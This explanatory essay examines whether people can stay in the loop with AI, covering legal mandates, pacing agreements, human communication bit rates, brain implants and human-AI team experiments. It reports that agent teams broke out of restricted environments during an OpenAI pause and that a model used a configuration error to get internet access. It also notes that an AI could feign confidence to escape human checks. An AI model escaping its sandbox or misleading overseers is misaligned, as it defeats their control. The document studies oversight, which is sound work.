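Defenders of hybrid systems can answer that machines will never replace people as the source of human preferences. If a system is supposed to serve the programmer's customers, only those customers can decide what they want. The commenter with the $1,000 test accepted that people who tell a well-aligned AI what they prefer remain a valuable part of the system even in the AI period, but wasn't sure whether that should count as a cyborg period.

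This role could survive a lot of competition because it takes so little time. Someone who spends a minute choosing a destination barely slows down a car that drives itself for hours. But this makes her more a customer than a working part of the system, since she chooses the goal at the start, judges the result at the end, and may not know what happened in between. A machine could also learn to predict her preferences well enough that asking her again isn't worth the delay. And, as with a merged AI, her preferences matter only if the system is already trying to serve her.

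An essay submitted to LessWrong goes further and claims that partnership between people and AI is the only stable arrangement in which people still matter. It considers four others, with AI as an adversary, a slave, an isolated adviser or a god, and argues that each breaks down or ends with people losing their influence. Partnership would last because neither side could manage without the other. The essay compares this to mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria and are now parts of our cells that the cells depend on. Designers would create the dependence between people and AI deliberately. For example, no AI could move money or launch weapons without approval from several systems under human supervision, and training would reward a model only if people regularly gave it feedback.

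The essay's own reasoning counts against this. It says that slavery and isolation fail because organisations that give their AI more freedom outcompete the rest. But an organisation whose AI didn't need those approvals would have the same advantage over the partners. The essay also concedes that rule by a godlike AI might be stable, but excludes it because people would have no leverage. That leaves only the much weaker claim that if people keep their influence, they will probably do so as partners.

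The comparison with mitochondria has a similar problem. A cell keeps its mitochondria because it needs what they do, but a hybrid system needs a supervisor's approval only because its designers added that requirement, and other designers can leave it out. The essay acknowledges that its safeguards are not guarantees and that people would have to build them early and defend them. Defending them against competitors would take a law or an agreement.

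### Requiring people by law

A law can remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in the loop by requiring every company to do it. If every bank must have a person review each loan refusal, no bank loses business to a rival that skips the review. The law would have to cover all serious competitors, and the penalty would have to exceed what a company gains by cheating. That gain increases as machines get faster.

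Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the leading example. It requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

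Article 14 covers only certain uses, so a coding agent that builds password pages would usually fall outside it. Even where it applies, it won't settle the question of speed, because for most systems it only requires people to be on the loop. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

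Gwern expected law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, or even stop it in places, but thought that "the pressure will always be there". The essay's example is the American drone programme. The military had promised to keep a person in the decision, but the Air Force was struggling to find and keep enough pilots, and Gwern saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Lawmakers can require a person's approval, but it is much harder to require that the person pay attention.

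### Agreeing to slow down

Developers could also agree to limit how fast the machines improve, which would limit *k* in Amdahl's law. When people take 10% of the original time and machines are 100 times faster, a hybrid works at about an eleventh of the speed of a rival without people. If an agreement limited machines to being 10 times faster, the hybrid would work at about half the rival's speed. Slower progress would also prolong the benefit of a better interface, which niplav argues lasts only until the AI has sped up by the same factor.

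In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), didn't call for an immediate slowdown. It warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and said that each company and each country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and its website later listed 1,171. They included Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

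Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the same theme on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The same day, President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

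Competitive pressure is strong enough that Anthropic, a developer that takes the danger seriously, has adopted the competitiveness objection as company policy. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Companies did pause that year, but only briefly. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of its training. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that during the pause teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, that some succeeded, and that OpenAI repaired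 the flaws they had used. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the public learned of this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and its share price rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Investors didn't obviously punish the company for the delay, but a broker's recommendation and its addition to a stock index that day may also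 have raised the price.

A six-week pause is little evidence that a company could fall behind for years and still compete. These pauses gave people time to repair safeguards, but none of them kept people in the loop by itself.

Amodei's second essay proposed federal rules that would address the competitive problem more directly. According to the Chinese version of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. If everyone must wait 60 days, a company can spend up to 60 days having people examine the new model without falling behind a rival that skips the examination.

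OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal a few hours later, calling for a limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improved. To reach the next level, a company would have to prove that its safeguards worked, beginning with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Companies would then need to keep their models' reasoning readable in order to advance, whereas today competition may make it less readable. OpenAI didn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

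These plans faced several obstacles. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, and OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, saw no need for a slowdown. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones can't. In early December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, said that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law or any real enforcement.

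A delay also helps only if people use it well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. OpenAI offered to publish a measure of how accurately its models predict text, as the closest thing to a model's IQ, but Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, so the results are hard to compare. Detecting cheating is even harder between countries. Shulman doubted that implants could keep people competitive, but he suggested in the same comment that American and Chinese leaders might be able to use the implants to verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty.

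## Measurements of how fast people can communicate

Advocates of brain implants say human communication is slow because it depends on the fingers and mouth, while critics such as Shulman attribute the slowness to the speed of thought. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister support the critics' view in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They gathered laboratory experiments, typing studies and competition records from most of the past century, and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits a second. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

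### Where the 10 bits come from

Their main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is fast. That is two words a second, or ten keystrokes if a word averages five characters. A keyboard with 30 keys for text seems to allow nearly five bits per keystroke, but English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. The typist's rate is therefore

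2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters. Meister derived the same figure more simply in an interview with The Transmitter. A typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about ten bits.

Only differences that matter to the task count. In symbols,

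*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*)

where *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the person's possible actions and *H*(*A* | *C*) is the entropy that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. Someone holding the manuscript can predict every keystroke of a perfect typist, so the second term is zero. If the typist yawns or hits a key slightly harder, the text stays the same and so does the rate.

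Zheng and Meister cite blindfolded speedcubing as evidence that finger speed is not what limits a typist. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record attempt took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits in that time, or 11.8 bits a second, with little work for the hands. If the hands were the bottleneck, solving the cube should take far longer than studying it, but competitors tend to split their time about equally.

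Memory contests give similar rates. One record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, about 5 bits a second. Another learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, nearly 18 bits a second. In laboratory tests where people press the key that matches a light, reaction time rises by a fixed amount for each extra bit in the choice, which gives a rate of about 5 bits a second.

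The figure of a billion bits a second comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in an eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million. These figures are capacities, whereas the 10 bits a second is what a person uses in a task. The ratio of 100 million to one that Zheng and Meister stress therefore compares two different kinds of quantity, but it still shows how little of what reaches people's eyes affects what they do. Showing a supervisor more of an agent's work on a bigger screen won't necessarily help them take in more of it.

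### Speaking and reading

The rates for language are higher, and supervisors and agents communicate mostly in language. Zheng and Meister report that Coupé and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings of speech in 17 languages and found a rate of about 39 bits a second. The calculation used for typing, which relies on Shannon's estimate, gives only 13 bits a second for English spoken at 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. The higher figure does not correct for much of the predictability of language that Shannon's estimate accounts for, so the true rate of speech is lower than 39.

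The reading rate is just as uncertain. Zheng and Meister estimate it from eye movements. A reader's eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which makes 28 to 45 characters a second, or 28 to 45 bits at one bit per character. At five characters a word, that is 340 to 540 words a minute. But they also say that a speed reader who triples the usual rate reaches about 700 words a minute and understands less, which implies an ordinary rate of about 230 words a minute, or 19 bits a second. The lower figure seems safer for a supervisor, who has to reread difficult passages.

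The figure of "about 10" bits per second therefore covers measurements from 5 to roughly 50, the highest being for recognising objects at a glance. A factor of four or five is negligible next to a ratio of 100 million, and Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are reliable only to within a factor of two. But it matters to someone supervising an agent, because a factor of four is the difference between reading a tenth of the agent's output and reading two-fifths.

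### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told the New York Times that counting those signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories (quoted in New Savanna, 2024).

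Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on the objection. The company takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions and records the body's posture ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This treats every combination of positions as equally likely at every moment, which is the same mistake as counting the keys on the typist's keyboard. An elbow is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second earlier, and walking moves the hips and knees in a predictable pattern. The rate would be much lower than 465 if it were measured the way Zheng and Meister measure typing, though it might well exceed 10.

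Zheng and Meister had considered another form of unconscious processing, in which the brain absorbs a great deal of information from the eyes. They used the example of an experiment with kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines with orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of 180, so their visual cortex reorganised. Even if a kitten learned this change perfectly, it learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reply about how vision develops, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about movement.

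For oversight, Sauerbrei's concession about conscious tasks matters more than his objection about unconscious control of the body. A programmer who approves a change or describes what she wants is doing a conscious task, and the signals that control her posture don't reach the agent.

These measurements also leave out the work of deciding what to say, since the typist copies a text and the card player memorises a given order. Someone who must work out whether an agent's plan is sound will usually produce fewer bits per second than someone copying a manuscript.

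But a few bits can convey a lot, as with the choice among 1,024 plans. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a speaker only has to update what the listener already knows about the conversation and the situation. "Keep the old page as well" has 25 characters, so it carries about 25 bits and takes a fast typist two and a half seconds.

### What people with implants have achieved

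Neuralink measures cursor control in bits a second. In the usual test, a square lights up in a grid and the participant clicks it with the cursor, so a correct choice among *N* squares earns about log₂ *N* bits. In January 2026 the company had 21 participants. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which draws on the company's own posts. Several participants had reached that range, and one exceeded 10 within his first week. Others typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that software turned into letters. These are the company's best results rather than averages, and the reports give no error rates for them.

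*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, March 2026) reports a typing study by BrainGate, a consortium that has tested brain implants for two decades. One of the two participants had a spinal cord injury and the other had ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. They attempted 30 different finger movements, and a decoder matched each movement to a key on an ordinary keyboard layout. A language model then used the preceding words to correct the result. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences. The faster participant reached 110 characters a minute, or 22 words. The slower one reached 47 characters a minute with 81% accuracy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *An Experimental Brain Implant Allows People With Paralysis to Type Their Thoughts*.

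*Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that healthy people type about 115 characters a minute on a smartphone. The faster participant therefore typed almost as fast as a healthy person texting. Edward Chang, who has worked on a speech decoder, told Scientific American that this was among the fastest typing yet achieved using signals from the part of the brain that controls movement (*Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*).

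Speech decoders are faster. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 45-year-old man with ALS who used a speech decoder at home for more than 3,800 hours. He had 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds the decoder estimated which speech sound he was attempting, and a language model turned the sounds into the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

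The newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right when its user repeated sentences from a screen. His everyday speech was harder to decode. By his own strict ratings, 53% of sentences came out exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly correct. One mostly correct sentence read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A friend would probably work out what he meant, but an AI agent given a mostly correct instruction might act on the part that was decoded wrongly.

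He also had to trade speed for accuracy. In the copying tests, he averaged about 31 words a minute with more than 99% accuracy when he tried to produce sound, and about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy when he moved his face silently. He reached 2.9 bits a second with the cursor.

A man in Neuralink's speech trial has used his implant to direct an AI agent. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that the company's engineers spent 72 hours at his home in October 2026. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which an agent running on Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, carries out on a computer. The system is a prototype with one user, and Neuralink has published no detailed figures on its speed, accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować*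 (2026). The man directs the agent by dictation, much as a person who can speak would. In March, Neuralink's decoder still needed a few seconds to turn brain signals into speech, according to Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !*.

Counting one bit per character, as for the typist, makes these results comparable with those for reading, speaking and typing. This measure doesn't subtract anything for errors, so it overstates the implants' performance.

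| Activity | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading English | 230 | 19 |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Copying a manuscript on a keyboard | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking through an implant at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Typing through a Neuralink implant, best result | 40 | 3.3 |
| Typing through a BrainGate implant, faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |

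### A device's data rate and a person's

Paradromics reports a rate far above any of these. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues implanted the company's device in the auditory cortex of two sheep and played them rapid sequences of tones (*Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*). Software predicted from the neurons' activity which tone each sheep had just heard. It recovered 201.9 bits a second from one sheep and 230.1 from the other, with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The rate was highest with tones about 10 milliseconds long, which works out to roughly two bits per tone.

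In the Paradromics test, experimenters played tones to sheep and used the device to read the tones from the animals' brain activity. This is a sensible test of hardware because fast tones supply more information than the device can pick up, so the result shows the limits of the device rather than the animal. But it measures a rate of hearing, not of communication, since the sheep weren't trying to convey anything. Paradromics cautions that performance on the test can't be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

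A person's messages are a small and unusual part of her brain activity. Jiang separates the signals a device can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and the information the person selects and confirms as her own. A decoder might pick up a word she considered and rejected, or a movement she prepared and then cancelled. If the device sent these on, the data rate would go up, but the agent would receive instructions she never meant to give. Asking her to confirm each one would reduce the rate to the speed at which she can decide.

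Extra electrodes can still help, because her intention is faint and spread across many noisy neurons, so a device may have to record an enormous amount of data to recover a few bits reliably. Jiang expects better devices to bring large early gains in accuracy and speed, then smaller ones as more of the delay comes from the person forming the next intention.

Devices with very different data rates sometimes have similar reported speeds in words per minute. Paradromics attributes this partly to delay, which a recorded demonstration can hide. The speeds would also tend to be similar if all the users were trying to speak or type at about the same pace.

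### Whether the channel or the person is the limit

For people with paralysis, the channel clearly limits how fast they can communicate. The man in Card and colleagues' study went from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he switched to silent speech, which he found less tiring. His thinking presumably hadn't sped up. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's speech trial aims for 140 words a minute, an ordinary conversational speed that would be a large improvement for the participants.

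In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk forecasts rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits a second, and perhaps a million within five years, faster than anyone could type or speak. But Zheng and Meister predict that his brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone. They think that he has fallen for an illusion, because a person could have any of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and it feels as though all of them are waiting to get out, when they can only come one at a time.

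Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could overcome the limit, though he said nobody knows why it exists. People seem to handle one deliberate task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a great advantage. A programmer with several agents would face the same restriction. She could switch between them, but running ten agents wouldn't let her make ten times as many judgements.

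In discussing implants, Zheng and Meister argued that most paralysed people can still speak, so a few words to a robot that guesses the rest would be enough. Paradromics disagrees, using an imaginary carnival game in which the player sees a picture on a screen and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. If a computer announced "cat", the player said "left" and a robotic arm threw the ball, the player would communicate the same single bit but miss the experience of playing.

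Paradromics sells implants, but its argument is fair for patients, who want to move and see as well as get things done. It has little bearing on the control of AI, because a supervisor needs to get the right decision to the machine and doesn't need to feel the ball. On that question, Paradromics comes close to agreeing with its opponents, conceding that their findings seem to undermine the idea that inputs and outputs are mainly what hold people back.

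The evidence does not yet prove that thought is the limit. Every measurement in Zheng and Meister's survey depended on people's eyes, hands or voice, even in the memory tests, where people used one of these to give their answers. Jiang therefore leaves open whether the brain holds a faster stream of plans or meanings that never shows in behaviour. The speedcubing result is evidence against a much faster stream, because studying the cube takes little movement. But competitors have to put the pattern into a form they can remember, which may be slower than having a thought.

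The implants can't settle the matter yet either, because their users are no faster than healthy people, as both sides would predict at this stage. A cursor score slightly above 10 bits a second doesn't contradict Zheng and Meister, whose own table includes higher rates. A real test would need a device whose users express their own messages several times faster than they can speak, without a language model providing the extra speed. To exclude that help, experimenters could ask for unpredictable messages and count only what the user confirms.

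Until someone runs such a test, the existing measurements support the critics' main point. Typing, talking, playing video games and memorising cards use quite different channels, but their rates are within about a factor of ten of one another. A better interface might plausibly let a healthy person communicate two or three times as fast as she types, but she could get most of that gain today by speaking. No measurement so far supports a thousandfold gain. The rate that matters for the data-rate theorem is the person's rate of correct decisions, however much data the implant records.

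### One reader and one agent

Machines have no comparable limit on their output. Zheng and Meister mention tournaments of the video game StarCraft where organisers had to slow programs to a human rate of actions before letting them play against people.

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so a person who reads 230 words a minute can keep up with about five tokens a second. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 2,250 words a minute, and it would take nearly ten people reading without a break to get through all of its output. An agent that writes 200 tokens a second would need almost 40 readers. Actual speeds vary with the model and the hardware, and companies run many agents at once.

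Those readers would only be reading, and checking code takes longer. The agent also keeps working while its supervisor answers. In the two and a half seconds she needs to type "keep the old page as well", an agent generating 50 tokens a second writes more than 90 words.

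## Experiments with human and AI teams

A supervisor can't read everything an AI agent writes, but she may not need to. If she has knowledge the AI lacks, a few good corrections could make the two perform better together than either would alone. Experimenters test this by giving the same task to people, to an AI, and to people working with the AI.

### The team against its better member

Suppose a programmer and an AI model each judge whether 100 code changes are safe. Alone, she is right about 70 and the model about 85. She then judges the changes again after seeing the model's verdict on each. She corrects 6 of its 15 mistakes but overrules 11 of its 85 correct verdicts, so the pair gets 85 + 6 − 11 = 80 right.

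*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the person and the AI. The programmer's team achieves augmentation but not synergy, because it does better than the programmer alone but worse than the AI alone.

Augmentation is enough if the law or distrust of the machine prevents the AI from deciding alone. The competitiveness objection is about synergy, because a rival can drop the person and keep the AI.

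The pair in the example could have done much better. If the programmer is right on 70% of the changes that the model gets wrong, at least one of them is right on 95.5% of all changes. To reach that score, she would always have to know which of them to believe.

Human and AI teams vary a lot in how well they work. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

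### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured all three conditions and found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 separate results.

Hedges' *g* allows results from such different tasks to be compared. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the teams did better than people alone, with a *g* of +0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did slightly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23.

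| Type of experiment | Team against its better member (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. The last two rows matter more for keeping people in the loop. When the person is better than the machine, the team does better than the person alone, but when the person is worse, the team usually does worse than the machine alone. If AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will move from the fourth row to the fifth.

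Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix oversight by giving people more information about the AI's reasoning. But in more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small average gain, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

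The experiments behind the average also had very different results, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the results from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. The meta-analysis left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where a partnership might be most useful.

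### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran the best-known recent trial with programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Anyone can read the code of such projects and propose changes to it. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

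Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut the time by 38% to 39%.

The developers were free not to use the AI when it wasn't useful, so in principle it should not have slowed them down. It did, evidently because they misjudged when it would help. Similarly, a chess player can always accept her program's move, but she can misjudge when to do so.

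The result applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their code extremely well, their projects had high standards, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. The trial also had no condition in which an AI worked alone, so it tested augmentation but not synergy.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new developers took 4% less (METR, 2026). Both margins of error include zero effect.

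METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks from the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

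Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated a threefold gain in speed. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the change in the value of their work than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

### Forecasters who argued with the machine

Vivienne Ming's pilot study of forecasting, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), included all three conditions. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each had one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each person estimated the probability of events such as economic or diplomatic developments, using questions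 from Polymarket, where people bet real money on outcomes.

Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Ming multiplied the result by 100, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores 4, and a forecast of 50% always scores 25.

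After the experiment, Ming sorted the forecasters who had AI into three groups by how they had used it. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own.

| Forecaster | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automator | 24 | 10.4 |
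| Validator | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborg | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The nine Cyborgs did better than the best single model, which scored 4.6. If that result holds up, some people working with AI can still forecast better than AI alone. But all 42 forecasters who had AI averaged about 13.6, barely better than people without it and far worse than the models alone.

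The Validators are the most worrying group because they formed a view and then consulted the machine, much as an overseer might. They did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their first guess rather than to challenge it.

There were only nine Cyborgs, and Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the comparison can't show that the Cyborgs' method caused their accuracy. They scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking, and might have done well however they used the model. Ming also didn't fix when people in the pilot made their forecasts relative to the market's odds, and does not report whether they could look those odds up. Anyone who copied the odds would have scored about 3.5. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger study with the categories fixed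 in advance.

Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions and withheld answers. The share of Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%. People who would otherwise have copied the model's answers could not, so their accuracy fell to the level of people without AI. Users rated the model 1 or 2 out of 10, which suggests that a company that built a tool to make people think might struggle to get anyone to use it.

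The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* reports that AI is beginning to surpass people at predicting which new businesses will succeed, a task that many had considered too dependent on human judgement to automate.

### Overseers with an AI assistant

Forecasters want the best answer wherever it comes from, but an overseer is checking a machine that nobody has decided to trust. Researchers at Google DeepMind study "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI that may be more capable than they are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters had to mark 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models as accurate or inaccurate.

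An AI rater with a search engine rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual non-experts recruited online rated 75.1% correctly, and a majority vote among them was correct for 80.6%. Based on the meta-analysis, letting these people overrule the AI would probably have made the ratings less accurate.

So the researchers divided the work between the AI and people. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. If more than 62% agreed, the AI's verdict stood. People decided the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI alone 60.5%, so the combination reached 89.3% accuracy overall, higher than either the AI or the people alone.

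Next, the researchers tested how best to help people with these hard sentences. They compared unassisted raters with nine groups that were each shown something different. Accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw search results and quotations from the web without the AI's reasoning or verdict. This help raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The reason is that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed it when it was wrong. They scored 84% to 86% when it was right, but significantly worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence the AI had found, without its conclusions, improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when it was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

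When the researchers collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote, the whole system reached 91.3% and made about 30% fewer mistakes than the AI alone. Practice may account for part of this last gain, since many of the raters had taken part before. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

This is the clearest recent case of a human and AI team beating a superior AI, and it did so by leaving about 85% of the decisions to the AI. Based on the published figures, the AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences where it was confident and no person checked. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This model was, but an AI that wanted to hide something from its overseers would have every reason to appear confident about it.

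In a later round, more experienced raters scored 82.7% without assistance, up from 75.1%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Experiments on beginners may therefore underestimate how well trained overseers can perform and overestimate how much AI assistants help them.

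Recchia and colleagues found similar deference with a simpler set-up. They told participants that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people talked with the model about questions outside their expertise. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In another study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones, perhaps because they were looking for reasons to agree.

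Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more hopeful results, in which people using a language model did better than either people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the team's success may have come from people following a simple rule of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

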